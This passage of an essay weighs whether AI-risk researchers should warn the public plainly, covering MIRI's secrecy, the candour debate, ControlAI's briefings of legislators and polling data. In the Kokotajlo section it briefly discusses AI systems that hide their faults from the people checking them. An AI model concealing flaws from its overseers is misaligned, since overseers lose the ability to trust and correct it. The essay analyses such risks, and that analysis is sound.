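*Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the kinds he distinguished. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed specifications. Publishing a warning while withholding the details therefore works only if the danger is mostly in the data. If the idea alone is enough for a capable person to start work, leaving out the details gives only brief protection.

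AI companies also have reason to be careful about what they publish because their rivals read it. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good, but he worried that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer when advanced AI arrives.

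Suppose one developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, and making its system safe would take six months. It can do the work and still finish first. But if publishing its methods has cut its lead to three months, it must either skip the safety work or lose the race. Openness about safety measures and goals does not have this effect, and Bostrom thought it was plausibly good for both present and future generations.

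His analysis therefore gives a company some reason to keep its training methods secret, but little reason to keep quiet about its safeguards. Capabilities are harder to decide, because warning people about AI usually involves telling them what it can do. If a company reports that its model can find serious flaws in banking software, it informs the banks but also tells every competitor that such a model is possible.

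In 2018, computer scientists debated the more general question of how to handle findings that could do harm. According to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish such findings and discuss technologies or policies that could limit the damage. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought that in rare cases researchers shouldn't publish at all. Clark accepted that this would set research back but thought it was justified. Scharre proposed withholding a harmful finding if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

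Scharre's test supports the hypothetical researcher's decision to report that her model gave out nerve agent instructions but withhold the questions that elicited them. Those questions may have taken weeks to find, but anyone could use them once they were published.

Several experts pointed to computer security as a model. Someone who finds a critical flaw in a program usually tells its developers first and announces it publicly after they have had time to fix it. For AI, this makes sense when a developer can fix the fault, as may be the case with the nerve agent questions. It makes less sense for the risk that people will lose control of AI altogether, because nobody has a fix. Waiting for one before telling the public would amount to the delay view. The same experts mentioned a compromise in which researchers publish their results but leave out code or training data that others could easily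 misuse.

Somebody also has to decide what to withhold, and the people who know enough to decide often benefit from secrecy. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a disagreement within AI safety over openness, including the fear that closed research would leave a few people with the power to create artificial general intelligence and choose its values. An outsider who sees a company withhold its methods can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public or its profits. The most consequential decision of this kind is whether to let anyone download and modify a model. Agreed rules would help, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models in this way. It proposes tiers of release that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

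### An institute that stopped publishing

MIRI went further than anyone else in the field in withholding research. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. MIRI was still open about the danger, and in the same announcement it called artificial general intelligence a likely cause of existential catastrophes.

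The institute was trying to work out basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, and Soares thought it very hard to predict where such an insight would lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for every number to show how large the error could be. Interval arithmetic doesn't speed anything up, so publishing a discovery like it would be safe. Or the insight might resemble probability theory, which isn't enough on its own to build a program that recognises cats but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since MIRI couldn't tell which kind it had, Soares argued for caution and "potentially very long delays".

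He was just as concerned about how publication affected the researchers. Some of them, including him, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, though this was only their impression. He also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that MIRI was in too much of a hurry to explain them.

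MIRI acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit and assess new researchers, get criticism from scientists elsewhere, and show donors that the work deserved support. Outside researchers would also lose insights they could have used. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but he still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default. Donors continued to fund MIRI, which reported about $6.4 million in support that year.

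MIRI's research might have failed even without secrecy, since most ambitious research fails and the problem was unusually difficult. But MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up the work, and slow progress was one of its reasons for giving up. When MIRI announced the policy, Clark told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step. That data was hard to use because outsiders hadn't seen the work. They couldn't tell whether a critic would have found the flaw sooner, or whether the ideas would have been dangerous if others had had them. By the end of 2023, MIRI expected to give policy and public communication a higher priority than research.

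### A witness who is not asked

A researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20%. A parliamentary committee invites her to testify about a bill that would make AI companies report serious safety incidents to a regulator. She supports the bill and explains accurately what it would do. Nobody asks how likely she thinks extinction is, and she doesn't bring it up.

Suppose an expert recommends a bill to a committee that would create a reporting rule, and she thinks it would lower the risk from 20% to 19%. Everything she tells the committee is true, but its members don't know that she thinks the law would leave nearly all of the danger in place. If she doesn't mention that danger, most listeners will assume she thinks a reporting rule is roughly what the problem requires.

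Someone who holds the delay view would approve of her silence, because journalists would repeat any such figure she gave at a public hearing and she couldn't take it back. A strict advocate of delay might prefer her not to testify at all, or to defend the bill only as a protection against fraud and cyberattacks. That advocate could admit that she was concealing something but argue that the stakes justified it.

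The two forms of the selective view give different answers. If the witness is selecting her audience, the legislators should hear the full story, but a hearing also reaches the public. The natural solution is to leave the figure out of her testimony and give it to the members or their staff in private. If she never tells them, her silence in the hearing is not selective disclosure, because she has treated the legislators as part of the public she meant to keep uninformed.

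If she is choosing her facts by how dangerous they are, she has no reason to withhold the probability, since nobody can make a weapon or a faster model from it. Scharre's test would allow her to share it, and so would MIRI's policy, which covered research results. Her strongest argument for withholding it would be that alarmed politicians might decide to build AI faster themselves. That was the only reason for asking others to keep quiet that OliviaJ leaned towards accepting.

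On the candour view, she should volunteer the figure because it is the most important thing she knows about the subject. She can still support the bill, as long as she adds that she thinks it falls far short of what the danger calls for.

Her silence would be merely tactful if the committee already knew her estimate, for instance because she was well known for having published it. If the committee doesn't know, and she realises that the members would want to but tells them neither publicly nor privately, she is concealing the estimate, even though nobody asked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum on AI by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario, one participant recalled, so she can't easily claim that legislators have no use for so speculative a number.

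She can avoid misleading them without giving a number. She could tell the committee that she considers extinction a serious possibility and that the bill would reduce the risk only slightly. She might still lose some credibility, though the evidence for that is mostly second-hand. If a member then asked how likely she thought extinction was, even the people who defended reticence in 2023 would expect her not to make the danger sound smaller than she believed it was.

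## The case for telling the public plainly and now

People who hold the candour view want experts to state the risk publicly without waiting for a committee member to ask. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making its models behave as intended, wrote on social media that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Proponents of candour expect little more from an individual expert than a public statement like this.

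Supporters of telling the public plainly and now give four reasons. Experts who believe AI could cause a catastrophe deceive people if they hide that belief. Plain warnings persuade better than cautious ones. Everyone who would die in a catastrophe is entitled to a say in whether to risk it. And outsiders can catch mistakes that a small, secretive group would miss. Advocates often treat these as one argument, but each can fail without the others. If officials responded better to cautious language, for example, the argument about persuasion would fail, but hiding the belief could still be deceptive.

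### When silence becomes deception

In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), a Conjecture post, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety field of lying. They had discussed pausing AI with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and kept hearing the same reasoning from people who thought it best to stop progress towards AGI but considered this infeasible. These people argued for a smaller measure instead, and expected to be taken less seriously on it if they admitted what they really wanted. They therefore chose their words tactically, while taking care never to state an outright falsehood.

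Leahy and Alfour don't think this care is enough. In their view, hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to tie further development to safety measures. They claimed that many people in AI safety loudly praised these policies but didn't say they believed a saner world would already have stopped development. When Leahy and Alfour called for a stop, listeners told them that most of the field disagreed. They argued that this silence made people who did speak out look more isolated than they were.

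They would follow the rule even when honesty seemed likely to increase the chance of a catastrophe. They argued that lies have more unintended consequences than people expect, and that an organisation's staff copy its leaders' behaviour. They accepted that anyone who began speaking honestly would suffer for it in the short term.

Some of the people they criticised denied having hidden anything. The definition is also broader than the usual one, under which a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, and someone who lets others draw a wrong conclusion misleads them without lying. Misleading people about a danger to their lives may be just as bad. But a duty to correct every false belief an audience might form would be impossible to fulfil, unlike a duty not to lie, so a rule against misleading silence has to specify when the duty to speak begins.

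Silence arguably deceives when listeners will draw a false conclusion from it, the speaker can foresee this, and they are relying on her for that information. An AI researcher's relatives don't conclude anything about extinction from a conversation about the garden. But a committee that hears her recommend a reporting rule does draw a conclusion about extinction, and it invited her to learn what she knew. A paper on reducing racial bias in AI misleads nobody by leaving out extinction, because no reader expects it to cover that.

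By this standard, whether someone deceived people by supporting responsible scaling depends on the wording. Saying that companies should adopt such policies does not imply that the policies are sufficient. But ARC, a research organisation that promoted them, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. One commenter on the post thought this language suggested, without argument, that a pause was not a sensible aim. If anyone involved privately thought a pause was necessary, the phrase was misleading. Leahy and Alfour's evidence that people did think so came mostly from private conversations, which readers couldn't check.

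Advocates of candour can also mislead people with true statements. In October 2023 the group Control AI hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London. The truck played a video of Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, and carried a slogan attacking responsible scaling. The quotations seem to have been accurate, but one commenter worried that people would assume those pictured agreed with the campaign's other claims. Christiano was a leading supporter of responsible scaling. The group's website was anonymous at first and only later named Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director.

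### Whether plain speech persuades

Nate Soares, MIRI's former executive director and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the best-known argument that candour also works. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people, especially those working in policy, to state their real fears "loudly and often". By courage he meant naming what you think is the real problem. He considered it cowardly to talk about terrorists and biological weapons if your main fear is superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), or to ask for attention to a "very small" chance of disaster if you think the chance is substantial. He did not object to politeness, or to telling a senator that you could work together where you agreed.

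He thought listeners treat a belief as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to treat a danger as obviously serious if she does. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

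A softened message can also fail because the proposal seems too modest for the danger that prompted it. SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors, because annual reports seemed too small a request from people who expected everyone to die.

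Soares admitted that SB 1047 couldn't settle his argument with the friend who had helped draft it, since each of them could explain the veto. He put more weight on the reception of his book, which made its case without softening it. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. The friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people would accept in public, but was still not sure that the bill should have been blunter, since what worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

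These are impressions, and Soares disclosed some of the ways they were filtered. Few of the famous people he cold-emailed replied. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including some who praised the book in private. He tried to keep a table of whom he had approached, but it "devolved into chaos". Nobody sent a gentler version of the book to a similar group of readers, so the endorsements can't show that bluntness worked better than caution would have. He was also asking his readers to preorder the book.

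The officials' behaviour supports both sides. They were willing to hear the warning, as Soares predicted, but unwilling to be seen agreeing with it, as cautious advocates feared.

Soares's argument also combines advice about what to say with advice about how to say it. One commenter who disagreed with him on many points still agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns. But he thought they could confidently say that the risk is real and society should do more about it, rather than that everyone will die. If confidence persuades people, moderates can use it too. Another commenter warned against treating a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, who may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are an idiot. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

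### What the briefings in Parliament can show

The group behind the truck, now a non-profit called ControlAI, has tried plain speech on a larger scale. Its staff approach British legislators, explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings that ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez had held by mid-May 2025. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators in person and the rest to their staff. Her later article, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that more than 100 legislators had signed by then.

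*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that the count reached 125 on 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the 125, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The front page of ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, claims that the group has more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters and has briefed more than 400 legislators in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

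The most useful result is that people signed ControlAI's statement even though it contained the word "extinction". When ControlAI first showed it to a number of MPs and their staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything with that word in it, and García Martínez sometimes believed them. The signatures are enough to prove that prediction wrong, without a comparison group.

It is much harder to show that the blunt message won more signatures than a cautious one would have. ControlAI won over about 48.5% of the politicians it met who were not already supporters. But these politicians had agreed to a meeting, and those who think the subject is nonsense are more likely to decline. The 125 signatories are about 9% of all British legislators, many of whom never had a briefing. To compare the messages properly, ControlAI would have to send everyone the same invitation, randomly choose who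 heard about extinction and who heard only about cyberattacks and fraud, and then ask both groups to support the same measure.

lgonza and a co-author did compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI had gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. A campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union had gained 87 MPs in about a year, with wealthy and well-connected backers. Zero Hour, a small climate group, had gained about 45 a year. The comparison suggests that ControlAI is good at recruiting legislators. But the campaigns differed in subject, decade and what they asked people to sign, so it can't isolate the effect of candour. The writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledged the conflict of interest.

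Signing the statement also commits a legislator to less than the briefing claims. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The signatory then agrees that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A cautious politician could accept all of this without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone.

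Later signatures are weaker evidence about the message than the early ones. García Martínez wrote that recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50, because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. She also attributed this to the growing harm from sexualised deepfakes. Growth may have slowed since then. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July.

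ControlAI has since drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. So a far more drastic request also attracted dozens of legislators. By then, however, that summer's AI incidents had been in the news for weeks, so the briefings can't explain all of that support.

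A plain warning can get a legislator's attention, but legislators also need a specific account of the harm and something to vote for. One interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what a single politician could do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now brings up practical steps much earlier. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, was the only sitting legislator lgonza could find who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began. He called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that he told Politico the following year that being scared was not enough for legislation, and that he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop.

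### A say in the risk

The argument from consent is that if AI developers expose other people to a serious risk of death, those people are entitled to a say in whether the developers may do so. They can't have a say in a risk they don't know about. Anyone who knows about it and keeps quiet therefore helps make the decision for them, even if he expects them to decide badly. This argument doesn't depend on whether warnings persuade anyone.

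Similarly, a surgeon has to tell a patient about the serious risks of an operation, even if she might then refuse an operation she needs. She has to know what could happen to her, roughly how likely it is and what the alternatives are, but she doesn't have to understand the surgery. An expert can tell the public the same things about AI without teaching anyone how it works.

The comparison is limited because a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself. If a company builds a system that escapes human control, people who objected will die along with those who agreed. But giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project, such as a dam or an airport. People must therefore have their say on a shared risk by taking part in a public decision, through elections, legislatures and open debate. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member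 of the House of Lords, supports a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in", so agreement among scientists would not be enough to lift the prohibition.

A right to a say is worth little without a way to use it. In a reply to an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, one LessWrong commenter argued that no existing method can faithfully combine humanity's preferences. If developers tried to let the public choose the goals of a superintelligent system, the commenter expected the American government to take over the process or the result to be close to random. This is a serious objection to a vote on what such a system should value, but a weaker objection to a vote on whether to build one, because people can reject a proposal without agreeing on what they want instead.

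In an NBC exit poll from the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That shows voters can act on the subject, but the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a data centre near her home would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction.

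Public support for AI safety rules is hard to turn into law. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strong legislation, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and the Democrats won 56 seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thought 60 votes were probably within reach but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard.

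Most people exposed to the risk don't vote in the United States. A farmer in Kenya would die in the same catastrophe but has almost no influence over AI companies in California or China. Telling her about the danger gives her information she may want and perhaps lets her government press for a treaty, but it gives her little say. The consent argument is therefore strongest as a reason to inform citizens of the countries where companies are building these systems. For everyone else, it supports international institutions as much as candour.

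### Mistakes that outsiders could catch

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, explained why he no longer thinks that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He had expected openness to intensify the race between developers, and he expected the winner to be someone who neglected safety or used the technology to seize power, so he thought it best for responsible people to reach AGI first.

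He used AGI to mean a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after creating it. He predicted that a company with AGI would keep it secret for longer while using it to automate its own research. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

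Kokotajlo worried most about faults that lead an AI system to keep people from noticing them, since even one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than people. He thought a secret project would most likely end with a small group believing their system had the right goals when it didn't. If the goals were right, that group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

Three of his beliefs had changed. He now thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not anyone announced a breakthrough. He expected the Chinese government to find out anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned about the American atomic bomb project while most of Congress did not. He had also underestimated the danger of concentrated power, and now thought even well-meaning developers would be tempted to abuse it.

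Kokotajlo had previously imagined openness as publishing everything, including a model's code and its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. He now wanted the public to know what the newest systems could do, and scientists to be able to study them, without terrorists getting the weights. Under the candour view, a company can still withhold its code and weights, as well as the questions that make a model give out nerve agent instructions.

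He proposed that once a company's systems passed an agreed test score, it would publish the best results its internal models had achieved. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and let its employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission. He estimated that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the systems. He acknowledged that the same small group would still make the decisions, and that he was not confident in any particular set of policies.

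The estimate counts checkers rather than the faults they would find. Suppose a company's own team has an 80% chance of noticing a certain fault, outsiders have a 50% chance, and the two groups work independently. The chance that everyone misses it then falls from 20% to 10%. But a system that hides its fault from the company may hide it from outsiders in the same way, and then ten thousand more people running similar tests would add little. Outsiders help most when they use different methods or have no stake in the answer. Kent had no stake in the collider at Brookhaven when he found the mistake in its published safety review.

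The change in Kokotajlo's view of the race also doesn't remove the danger Bostrom described, that a leading company loses the time it needs for safety work. Rivals who are already working as hard as they can might still learn from an announcement which line of research to pursue. Kokotajlo answers that the rivals who matter most will have learned this through spying. That is plausible for the Chinese government, but less so for a smaller company without an intelligence service. But test scores and safety cases reveal far less than methods do, so this danger is mostly a reason not to publish how a company made a system more capable.

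Kokotajlo's argument applies mainly to companies, because they hold the facts that outsiders would need. It gives an individual researcher little reason to announce her estimate of the probability of human extinction, but a strong reason to publish a test result or object to a weak safety case.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. If an auditor reported only to the company and the White House, more people would be checking the system, but the public would still have to take their word for it.

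## What public warnings have done to opinion and to AI development

People who would delay warning the public about AI expected a warning to cause fear, a partisan quarrel and a rush of new AI companies, while those who would speak plainly expected people to listen, and governments and companies to slow down. Experiments, polls and the events of 2026 now provide evidence on several of these predictions.

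### Small changes of mind

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made his case for about 13 minutes, then took objections and questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then from the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead with AI development largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people whose two answers they could match.

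The jump looks larger than it was because people chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60%, and the median is the midpoint of the band containing the middle answer. When the middle answer moved up one band, the median rose by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 33% gave a higher answer and 7% gave a lower one.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts may have already heard all of Soares's arguments, or they may have been better able to judge Kestin's objections, but ten people are too few to tell.

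The Harvard audience was also unusual in starting at 50%. When a 2023 survey put a similar question to AI researchers, without the assumption about unimpeded development, their median answer was 5%. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and he and Kestin had no control group. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching second answer. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the rise would look bigger than it was. Some may also have felt awkward about disagreeing with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous.

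Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control produced the highest average response, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance. The study had no control group, and asking people how a text has changed their minds encourages them to report a change. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

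Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide a better test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, along with the opening lines of each article, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

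Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's rating of its capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Each person took part only once, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even a week.

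Repeated warnings might have a larger effect than that, but national polls show little sign of it. In May 2023, after the open letter but before the statement on extinction, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In April 2025, 56% of respondents worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to a poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In September 2026, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll quoted by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. The three questions differ too much for a change of a few points to mean anything, but a large shift in public opinion should still have shown up.

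Answers to questions that pollsters repeated word for word are a better measure of change, and they haven't moved much either. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after a summer of incidents and warnings, the figure was 53%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

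The public may already have been familiar with the idea. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver who was asked about AI brought up *The Terminator*. People who have known that story since the 1980s can agree that an AI catastrophe is possible without having learned anything from a scientist. A warning might still change whether they think it is likely, soon, or worth voting on.

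### Present harms have kept their place

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess risks in public, quotes this line to dispute it. The editors' worry was reasonable because attention is finite. Voters and legislators who spend an hour on extinction might otherwise have spent it on biased hiring software.

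Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether reading headlines about existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its estimate was a slight increase of 0.11 points. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

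An experiment in which people read five headlines can't show how news coverage or foundation budgets change over a year. The record for 2023, when interest in extinction rose fastest, is mixed but mostly suggests that AI's other harms still got attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. At the British government's AI summit in November, however, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

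None of this shows what campaigners against bias would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a shift in their priorities might not have appeared that year. Three years later, more Americans still worried about ordinary harms than about extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction.

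### Panic and its opposite

The fear that plain talk would cause "social havoc" is an old one. Sociologists have studied how people behave in fires, floods, bombings and industrial accidents since the 1950s, and they have found that panic, in the sense of blind flight without regard for others, is rare. People usually look for their families, help strangers, and wait too long for more information. They often don't take disaster warnings seriously enough to leave.

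The same researchers found that officials expect panic far more often than it happens, and sometimes withhold or soften warnings as a result. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess called it "elite panic" when people in authority fear public disorder, provoke it or panic themselves. An AI expert who keeps quiet to prevent mass hysteria may also be overestimating how likely the public is to panic.

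But disaster research mostly concerns immediate physical danger that people can see and act on. The Effective Altruism Forum writer was thinking partly of the stock market, where an investor who is personally calm may still sell because she expects everyone else to. The research also offers little evidence about prolonged dread that people can't escape, which might lead to despair or to young people abandoning their plans. It is therefore strong evidence against rioting but weaker evidence against the other harms the writer feared.

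Polls on AI seem to show something more like indifference. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues most important to them. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The title's "don't care" is a little harsh, since someone who can't pay the rent has a good reason to put prices first. Some respondents may also never have thought about the question until the pollster asked.

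That poll ran in late May and early June 2026, before the summer's incidents. By the November exit poll, AI and data centres weighed heavily with voters, but people in a democracy are supposed to consider their worries when choosing a candidate.

### A party gap that opened late

For several years, the prediction that AI would become a partisan issue looked wrong. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favors caution about AI, but other pollsters found a similar balance between the parties. According to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans were the more worried party from 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, with 50% of Republicans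 and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. Eichen and colleagues, who study partisanship, expected a partisan divide over regulation but found that party made no significant difference to people's views after accounting for characteristics such as age, education and ideology.

The 2026 polls are less even. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked 2,140 adults about it in late September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown by 2024 vote from Politico's 13–15 September poll of 2,064 adults.

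| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the human race | about 75% | about 75% | Axios |
| April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | Eichen and colleagues |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72%* | 61%* | The Blaze |
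| September 2026 | Development should pause | 58%* | 44%* | The Blaze |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News |

*People who voted for the left or the right in 2024. The figures for "at least a moderate risk" add three answers together.

The gap on the pace of AI went from 5 points in YouGov's poll to 22 in AP-NORC's. Some of that difference must come from the polls' different samples and wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a mid-September poll, even concluded that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". But most of the gaps in the later polls are wider than those in the earlier ones, and all of them run in the same direction.

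Public warnings may have shifted opinion about AI, but the president may have too. Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from the politicians they already support. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026 Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the parties' earlier positions. A change of president would explain that reversal more easily than new opinions about the technology.

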